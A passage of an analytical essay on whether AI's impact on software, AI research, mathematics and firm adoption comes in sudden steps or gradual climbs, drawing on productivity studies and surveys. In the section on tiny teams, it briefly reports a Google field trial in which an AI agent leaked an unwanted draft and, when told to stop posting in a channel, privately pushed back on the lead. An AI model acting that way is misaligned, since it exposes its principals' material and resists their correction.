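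A gain worth a few months of progress can still be enough to cross a threshold. In the example of the 20-step job, suppose the model stays at 95% per step, but a new harness runs a test after each step and lets the model fix half of its mistakes. Reliability rises to 97.5% per step and the average time falls from 61 minutes to 42, which is most of the improvement the better model achieved. A product released in the summer of 2025 might have caused the same excitement with the models of the time, but none did.

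### Willison's later inflection points

Willison counts two more inflection points in 2026 and credits both to models. The first came in June and July with Claude Fable 5. He now uses the term "Fable class" for models that will keep trying until they solve a problem, if the user defines the goal and supplies the right tools. In November he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and used them to locate a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

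The second was in 3D modelling and games, where the tools (Blender and Three.js) had existed for years. In August, Fable 5 built him a game that played badly, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built a better one that became dull after 90 seconds. In October, he told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game much more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. The games and instructions differed, so the comparison is loose. By his account, the improvement in 3D work took about four months and involved models from three companies, which sounds more like a rapid but gradual rise than a sudden step.

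Willison tries new models as soon as they come out, so he is more likely to notice a change in the model than a gradual improvement in the harness. He also admits that a threshold is hard to recognise up close. He has finished a lot of work with Fable 5.2 and still can't decide whether it is a fourth inflection point or another increment.

One episode could have provided a much better test. The US government placed Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release, and Willison didn't get it back until 1 July. For those weeks, programmers had to go back to an older model in the same product. A firm with daily records could compare the work its staff finished before, during and after the ban. Programmers had Fable for only three days before the ban, and they might have postponed their hardest jobs until it returned, but it is rare for a popular product to lose a model and then get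 it back.

### How many released an overhang

Of the four jumps, only ChatGPT seems to have been mainly the release of an overhang. Anthropic's launch of Claude Code to its own engineers may be another example, within a single company. The November 2025 jump came mainly from better models, as did both of Willison's later ones if he is right. Separating the effects of product and model in OpenClaw's case would require the experiment on older models. The switcher increased free users' use of reasoning, but it is doubtful that they wanted more of it.

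We can't use this tally to estimate how often products release overhangs, because these cases are famous for having been jumps. Products that were built on capable models but attracted no users have left little trace. The cases also don't support the prediction that a longer wait produces a bigger jump. ChatGPT and the switcher each came ten or eleven months after comparable models, but ChatGPT created a mass market and the switcher lasted four months for most of its users.

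In 2022 almost nobody outside programming had a convenient way to use a language model, so one good product could make many of a model's existing abilities useful at once. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw now give new models access to files, tools and users from the day they come out. By OpenRouter's count, people have run OpenClaw with 504 models. In work that these products cover well, unused abilities have little time to accumulate, and the next jump is more likely to come from a model that crosses a capability threshold. A large overhang could still exist in work for which nobody has built a good general harness, particularly where the model would need records or permissions that a programmer working alone can't provide.

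## Software development, from lines of code to releases and jobs

A new product should be more likely to make output jump in software than in any other field. Programmers have the best harnesses, need no licence to use them, and use them heavily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Sites like GitHub also keep a dated record of much of what programmers produce.

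### More than 100,000 programmers on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* is the largest study of how much coding tools raise output. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used its Copilot tools. They compared three generations of product: autocomplete; interactive agents such as Claude Code, which work under a programmer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

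Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active programmer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier, because people often adopt a tool just as they are getting busy. Going back a year also kept undetected users of the new tools out of the comparison group. The table shows how much more the adopters produced 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Rise in weekly output | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
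|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
| Cumulative | 1,630% | 290% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

The last row adds up the separate estimates, because programmers usually keep their old tools when they adopt new ones. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% when autonomous agents are added too. The number of projects a programmer works on rises by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents because they couldn't publish a release themselves.

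Some accounts of the study mix up these rows. Quartz (2026) credits the 741% rise in code and the 20% rise in releases to "conversational assistants", which sounds like chatbots. Both figures are for interactive agents, and the study didn't estimate a separate effect for chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor pair an eightfold rise in code with 30% more releases, but in the study the eightfold rise came with 20% more releases, and the 30% increase came with a 17-fold rise in code.

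The 20% figure also combines very different results for different products. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by only about 1% among users of GitHub's interactive agent and hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex. These gaps may reflect differences between the adopters as much as differences between the tools, and the estimates for single products are imprecise.

Two design choices affect how to read the averages. Demirer and colleagues calculated each programmer's percentage change and averaged these, so someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 100 to 200. Commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% in the most active. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise in total commits of about 70%, compared with 109% in the table. For releases, the sample includes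 only people who had published one in the 11 weeks before adoption, about a sixth of the Claude Code adopters. This excludes people who published their first program because of AI, so the study may miss some of the growth in finished software.

### How much of the gain came from writing code

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 from the effects of autocomplete alone. At that value, extra code is of little use without more human work to go with it. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any effect on later stages must have passed through the stages in between. The best fit gives the output of the previous stage a weight of 0.75. They call the exercise suggestive because it assumes that every stage works the same way and human effort stays fixed.

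With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they probably also helped with later stages, such as assembling changes and describing them for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, which all rose far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. The evidence from releases is weaker, because the gap between 10% and 20% is only about twice its standard error.

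### More apps, but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether the extra software reached the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google Play began a modest recovery after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

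In the three stores with usage data, each month's new apps attracted no more total use in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because someone who builds an app for their own family may value it a lot without adding to the store's ratings. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of extra use could be due to poor apps or customers' limited attention, and that agents had existed for barely a year.

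The study also leaves out the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, because it covers only public projects and app stores. It doesn't measure quality directly. People chose when to adopt the tools, and no matching method can fully correct for that.

### Whether output jumps or climbs

In the first week after programmers adopted an interactive agent, their commits rose by 259%. Much of this was probably experimentation. When programmers adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, their commits rose by 413% in the first week, but the increase later shrank to 23%. With interactive agents, commits were up by an average of 115% over the first ten weeks, 90% over the next ten and 109% over the ten after that. Releases increased gradually, with no clear break in the trend at adoption.

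Individual developers' coding increases suddenly, while their output of finished software rises gradually. Across GitHub, monthly merged pull requests and new projects both began growing faster in early 2025, with a larger acceleration in pull requests. That looks like a change of slope rather than a jump, although GitHub's totals would probably hide a jump among a small group of users.

Companies may be slower than individuals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools. The study's records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. When a developer started using AI, their pull requests rose by about 12%. The number kept rising as the developer used AI more,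 and had roughly doubled after nine months. The company as a whole reached its target in the tenth month.

This is much closer to a gradual rise than a sudden step, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate by He et al. is that AI raised each developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods are too strict because they treat the company's steep rise in early 2026 as a general trend.

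The two studies suggest different reasons for the climb. He and colleagues emphasise accumulated use, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people need time to learn. But when they tried to measure the effects of new models, an invented release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they can't separate learning from better models. Demirer and colleagues have a better test, because they followed programmers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These programmers' extra output fell and then levelled off through the summer and autumn of 2025, so several months of practice had apparently done little for them. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. I suspect better models explain most of the climb among enthusiasts, while ordinary employees and their companies also have more to learn.

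In early 2026, Microsoft made coding agents that run in a terminal widely available to engineers whose code editors had included Copilot for years, so its experience is closer than most to a test of a new product. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with a range of roughly 15% to 34%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. Better models also came out during that time, and early adopters may have been unusual, but a gain of about a quarter seems plausible for a better harness in a company already used to AI.

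Even at Microsoft, engineers with access to GitHub's terminal agent didn't all start using it at once. Their odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager were already using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether engineers copied their coworkers or similar people worked together.

### Why randomised trials have become harder

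A randomised trial should avoid the problem of people choosing when to use AI. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 developers to work on more than 800 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, the estimated change in time was −18% for developers from the first trial (range −38% to +9%) and −4% for new recruits (range −15% to +9%). Both ranges include no effect.

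METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some tasks back from the trial. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Time has also become hard to measure, since people now work on something else while an agent runs.

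METR's next study, a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Some tasks take so little time with AI that people do more of them, even when they don't matter much. A researcher might build an elaborate dashboard for data that needed only a quick look.

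Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know this result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who reported the most extreme gains, and it concluded that both had exaggerated. The survey's estimates are shaky, but they rise steadily over time. On one question, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

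### Decide, execute, deliver

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology, June 2026) explains why so much code turns into so few releases. It describes software development as a sandwich of three kinds of work. The first is deciding what to build, which means understanding users, the market and the organisation's priorities. The second is executing the plan by designing and writing the program. The third is delivering the program, which means testing it, integrating it with other software, maintaining it and answering for its failures. Engineers move back and forth between these kinds of work rather than completing them in phases.

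Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer, execution, and left the other two largely unchanged. They say coding was never most of the job, citing a review of research from before AI agents in which the share of time developers spent coding ranged from 9% to 61% across studies. Both outer layers also require people to understand the code and the business, which takes time however fast an agent writes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even instant, perfect execution would change little from here, and that better models alone will not overcome the constraints in the other two layers.

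They argue that once firms can delegate a decision to AI, it no longer gives any of them a competitive advantage, because rivals can delegate it too. People then move on to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps getting more complicated. This is a good reason to expect firms to keep employing engineers, but a poor reason to expect slow output. If AI makes half of today's decisions, a team may release much more software while its members stay just as busy.

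The delivery layer is easier to test, because companies have started to automate it. He and colleagues studied a company where each reviewer's load doubled as pull requests multiplied. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half.

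Narayanan and Kapoor write that shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a software team's existence. This company stopped having people review about a third of its changes and so far hasn't faced such a threat. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. But these crude measures of quality miss security holes and hard-to-maintain code, and the company may have let AI handle only its safer changes.

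Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, in which users kept only 44% of the agents' code. Changes that users accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-written code. The volunteers who shared these sessions may not be typical, but the result is a good reason not to treat a flat reversal rate as proof of quality.

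Agents have also begun testing code and preparing pull requests. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autonomous agents increased pull requests by 72% and commits by only 34%, the reverse of the usual pattern, because the agents open pull requests themselves. Deployment changed less because they still couldn't publish a release.

The claim that the outer layers resist automation already looks wrong for routine review, at least at one company that was unusually keen on AI. Better models presumably helped, since few companies would have trusted the coding tools of 2023 to review each other's work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that society can choose to keep people accountable whatever AI can do. That may be wise, but in software it would require laws or contracts, because this company voluntarily gave up much of its human review in less than a year.

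Other obstacles are less likely to disappear quickly. At the same company, adopting AI raised developers' pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. This resembles David's account of electrification, in which the first large gains came in industries that needed new factories anyway.

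### Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code

Anthropic has reported a much steeper rise than any of these studies. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported these figures in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), citing an amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

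The rise looks sudden when compared with earlier figures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products. That eightfold increase took about 22 months, which means output doubled every seven or eight months. At that rate, going from eight times the 2024 level to 45 times would take about 19 months. It took three, so Anthropic is about 16 months ahead of its trend.

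That would be a clear step in task output if the two figures measured the same thing, but they may not. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the eightfold figure as the code merged by a typical engineer. The later figure seems to be an average over all engineers, which a few people running thousands of agents could raise enormously. The two earlier points are also weak evidence of a trend, especially since much of the growth probably came after Claude Code's launch. Even a real jump wouldn't show that a product caused it, because Anthropic's models improved during the same months.

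Much less is known about finished output. The best clue is a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, which The Next Web also reports. When the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code, the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI. METR's results suggest that even this estimate is probably too high. There seems to be no similar estimate for the third quarter.

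Anthropic's model releases provide a rough check. In 2025 it released Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about three months apart on average. At 45 times that pace, it would now release a new model every two days. Training a model takes weeks of computing and then safety tests, and more code does little to shorten either, so nobody would expect releases that often. We can therefore learn little about a company's main product from a count of code. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how long its features take to get from decision to release, how many are still in use after six months, and how often they fail.

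### Jobs

Software employment in the United States is still growing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which Federal Reserve economists estimate that it has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. This effect is substantial, but it looks like a change in the growth rate rather than a sudden drop.

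The estimate leaves out self-employed people, so some of the missing employees may have started their own businesses. It also defines coders by their skills, so it includes many jobs that few people would call programming. And it is an average over a period that began more than two years before interactive agents became common, so it can't show whether hiring changed when they arrived.

Layoff records show almost no job losses attributed to AI. Since March 2025, New York has required companies that report mass layoffs to say whether automation was a reason and, if so, whether the technology was AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none cited AI. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers the notices covered. Companies may have reasons not to disclose AI's role. More importantly, according to research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor,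 AI affects employment mostly through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

Some companies publicly blame AI for layoffs. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited the improvement in models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and one of its data scientists said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". Narayanan and Kapoor say that the facts were similarly at odds with the announcement in every story of AI-driven layoffs of software engineers they examined. They make an exception for firms such as Chegg, which lost homework-help customers to AI.

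They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. It also means jobs could fall suddenly without a jump in output. Every executive hears about an impressive launch in the same week, and many could decide to cut staff before they know whether the product works for them. A sharp fall in employment would then be poor evidence that the product had released an overhang.

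In the longer run, jobs depend on how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow enough that there might be more software engineers than now, as has happened since the 1950s. That growth isn't assured, since the number of new apps in the app stores doubled without any increase in use. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that consumers' attention is limited, whereas businesses still have countless processes that software could handle. That is plausible, but Demirer and colleagues' data don't cover business software.

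## How fast impact has moved in research, in firms and in the whole economy

Customers, old code and reviewers slow software companies down. Researchers at AI companies face fewer obstacles, since they get new models first and can change how they work without asking a client. Mathematicians need little more than a subscription to an AI model, and a computer can check many of their results. If AI's impact comes in steps, the steps should be largest in AI research and mathematics, smaller in ordinary firms and hardest to see in national statistics.

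### AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

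Two figures can't show whether this rise was a step, though it looks like one. Reuters gives a starting point of 1% in March. A logistic curve from there to 26% in August would pass through about 2, 4, 8 and 15% in the months between, without a jump. A leap from 3% to 20% in one month would fit the two figures just as well. The category may also exaggerate the change. If raters count Claude as the leader once it makes most of the decisions on a task, a model that goes from making 45% of them to 55% on many similar tasks would lead a lot more work after a modest improvement.

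A stronger model probably explains more of the rise than a new product does. Anthropic's researchers already had Claude Code in February, while their models improved much during the year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, finds that the company made six to eight months of normal benchmark progress in two. By AI Impacts' formula, the model arrived four to six months early, a modest step in capability. But the work also required building an internal platform, on which about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. Running an older model on that platform would show how much the platform contributed.

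The pace at which Anthropic's models improve is a better measure of finished research than who led the work. After an 11-week study, METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or three times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models had been improving relatively slowly before.

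METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubled pace is a change of slope rather than a step. The pace rose much less steeply than Claude's share of the work because other parts of the process didn't speed up as much. In June, The Next Web reported that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

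Researchers disagree about how much more productive staff must become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that this would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the observed gain to be fourfold, so Anthropic's estimate implies a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood argues that about fivefold would be enough. If METR is right that the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, Redwood's figure looks more plausible, because even the highest guesses of the productivity gain in METR's informal polls of Anthropic's staff were around 12-fold, far below 40-fold. Bottlenecks in AI research therefore seem to exist but to be less severe than Anthropic thought.

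OpenAI's figures also rise quickly, though unevenly across tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished without help 23% of research jobs that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. For jobs of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. If these differences persist, research tasks will cross their thresholds at different times, even within one company using one set of models. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

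### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

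It is hard to credit a product with these results, because the model was given only a single prompt and the public couldn't use it. The results could still reflect an overhang if older models could have solved many of the same problems but nobody had asked them to. Giving those models the same 4,000 problems would settle this. The date is also slightly misleading, because OpenAI published all the results, hundreds of them, on one day, and the model may have solved the problems over several weeks.

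Forecasters did not expect AI to advance so fast in mathematics. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that betting markets were still predicting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems, in 2035. One leading mathematician had expected to wait until at least 2050. A few weeks later, in November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved it. This shows that the forecasts were too cautious, but it is a single event and so does not show a break in a measured trend.

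The share of papers that acknowledge AI use gives a better trend. According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to a Quanta Magazine article on authorship. A logistic curve through the April and August figures predicts roughly 60% in November. The actual share was somewhat lower, so OpenAI's October release doesn't seem to have caused another jump. This is a rough check, because the two counts may define disclosure differently.

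If nobody disclosed AI use when ChatGPT came out and 4% did in April 2026, a straight line through those two points would not reach the August figure until more than 17 years after August 2026. An S-curve that was already rising fast in April would reach it on time. Mathematicians experienced the same change whichever curve fits, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) calls it a "sudden shift".

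Part of the increase may come from researchers disclosing AI use more often rather than using it more. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new paper in two fields during one week in September. He also wanted to contact authors and press them to report their methods properly. In October, Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) called on journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure compulsory. If they do, the reported share could jump in a single month without anyone changing how they work.

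Disclosure also doesn't measure how much AI contributed. In August, 25% of preprints mentioned AI, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. A count of papers doesn't measure finished mathematics either, which other people have to check, understand and build on. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. The code speeds up checking, but readers still have to work out why a result is true and which of the 722 papers matter to them.

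### Tiny teams in large firms

Ethan Mollick, who studies how organisations use AI, reports the largest gains inside ordinary firms. He hears from executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively, and almost all of them describe a few teams of two or three people that have become ten to a hundred times more productive in the past year. These teams finish projects on which dozens of people had spent months. But the companies as a whole have had political infighting and strain instead of a productivity boom.

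These multiples seem too high to take literally, at least as gains in useful output. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, and three teams of three become 50 times as productive. Those nine people would do the work of 450, adding more than 4% to the firm's output, and executives would notice. Either the gains are exaggerated, as METR found with some programmers, or most of the extra work is held up before it reaches a customer. Mollick gives some evidence for the second explanation, since the tiny teams keep intruding on the legal, marketing and sales departments.

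Mollick largely blames the products. AI companies have built tools for one person working with one AI or directing many agents, so a firm of 10,000 people ends up with 10,000 private accounts. If he is right, there is an overhang in products for groups, and a good group product could make many firms more productive at about the same time.

The first attempts suggest the models may not be ready. Researchers at Google put an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months, with its own account and permission to act without being asked. It got a lot of work done, but it also answered a casual question about a poster by posting a link to a draft that its owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. It bothered senior people with minor problems, and when an engineering lead told it to stop talking in a team channel, it privately asked him to take such feedback "offline".

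Mollick had similar trouble with Claude Tag on his own team, where nobody knew whether Claude was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator. A better product could give it a clearer role. But Mollick also thinks models misjudge hierarchy and unwritten social rules, and a new interface can't fully correct that. Much of what looks like a product overhang in group work may therefore depend on better models, which programmers also needed when they found earlier coding agents inadequate.

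### Power users and typical users

As evidence for a capability overhang, OpenAI's January 2026 report compared how much reasoning the company's models did for different subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. The user at the 95th percentile received seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. So power users send somewhat more than twice as many messages and also ask for harder work in each one. OpenAI's employees use 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber.

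Lack of access can't explain a gap between people on the same plan, so the gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion. It is weaker evidence that users are leaving value unused, because extra reasoning costs OpenAI money but may not help the user. Power users can include someone who asks for a long analysis of a trivial question but not a doctor who gets a vital answer from one short question.

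Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Leading countries use three times as much reasoning per subscriber as lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) takes the gap to mean that some countries are already using AI to solve harder problems, whatever their resources. But $20 a month is a lot in Pakistan, so the people who pay it are probably unusually serious about AI. OpenAI acknowledges this selection effect in its notes on method.

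A single ratio from January 2026 is compatible with both the step view and the gradual view. The figures would be far more useful if OpenAI published them every month, because readers could then see how quickly the gap between typical and the heaviest users narrows. Rapid narrowing after a good new product would support the step view, while narrowing only after years of training and practice would support the gradual view.

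### One country, many adoption rates

The share of firms that use AI ranges from a quarter to nine-tenths, depending on the survey. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares several measures and warns against treating them as estimates of the same thing. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the Census Bureau's latest figures by sector. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*.

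| Source | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | US businesses in its payment data that paid for AI that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that actively use AI |
| McKinsey, spring 2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

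McKinsey's respondents often work for very large organisations, while Ramp, a finance software company, sees only the businesses in its own data. The Census Bureau's sample includes many tiny firms. None of the four sources measures how deeply a firm uses AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Payments for AI jumped after ChatGPT's launch and have risen steadily since, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The jump fits the earlier conclusion that ChatGPT released an overhang. The steady rise afterwards, even as AI companies kept launching products, is what the gradual view predicts for firms.

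### How a new question created a false step

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 American businesses. It used to ask whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, found that adoption by that measure rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%.

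The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump in reported AI use to a change in the survey's wording, which let firms count uses such as marketing, administration and finance. In Europe, production accounts for only about 21% of the ways in which firms use AI. At the old rate of about a quarter of a point a month, reported use would have taken roughly two years to reach the new figure. Someone who hadn't read the questionnaire could have mistaken the jump for one of the clearest steps in the AI economy. The release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 that month would have seemed a plausible cause.

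The old wording also misled people in the other direction. Surveys of workers found that 35–40% used AI in their jobs, while the Census Bureau reported that 5–7% of firms did. Several early papers took the low figure as evidence of slow diffusion. The St. Louis Fed economists think the gap was mostly an illusion, and estimate from European data that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. Responses to the new question have so far shown a lower share, which the economists attribute partly to the question's short list of examples.

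Researchers also could no longer compare the two periods directly. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a Census economist who worked on the survey had opposed the change for this reason. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau has since changed the question again to comply with an executive order. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Any jump or fall in the figures for late 2026 could therefore also come from the new wording.

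The growth rates measured within each wording of the question can still be compared. Assuming a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, adoption grew at almost the same rate under both wordings, and at that rate it takes nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90%. The same calculation gives very different speeds for research.

| What is spreading | Start | End | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
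| Claude leading Anthropic's research | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | 6 months |
| Mathematicians disclosing AI use | 4%, April 2026 | 25%, August 2026 | 8 months |
| AI use by US firms with 250 or more staff | About 30%, early 2026 | 40.7%, October 2026 | 6.5 years |
| AI use by US health care and social assistance businesses | 18.1%, November 2025 | 27.6%, autumn 2026 | 7 years |
| AI use by all US firms | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, autumn 2026 | 9 years |

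The rows measure different things, and each research row relies on only two data points. But a tenfold difference is too large for definitions alone to explain. Few barriers and rapid spread seem to go together.

Health care businesses have adopted AI slightly faster than the average, though Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a heavily regulated sector to lag. This is probably because the survey counts as adopters both a dentist who drafts letters with a chatbot and a hospital that lets AI read scans. Regulation restricts the second use much more than the first, so it may greatly affect health care's output without showing up in the adoption rate.

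Firms also seem to know roughly how fast they will adopt AI. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that the actual share at the end of June was the same. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% expected to be using it six months later. The actual share in early autumn was a little higher. Most firms that adopt AI evidently plan to do so in advance, which makes a sudden rush after a product launch less likely. But because slightly more firms used AI in 2026 than had expected to, some may have changed their minds after trying new models.

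### Output per hour and data centres

American output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. It should have been unusually high if AI's benefits were already reaching the whole economy in a large step.

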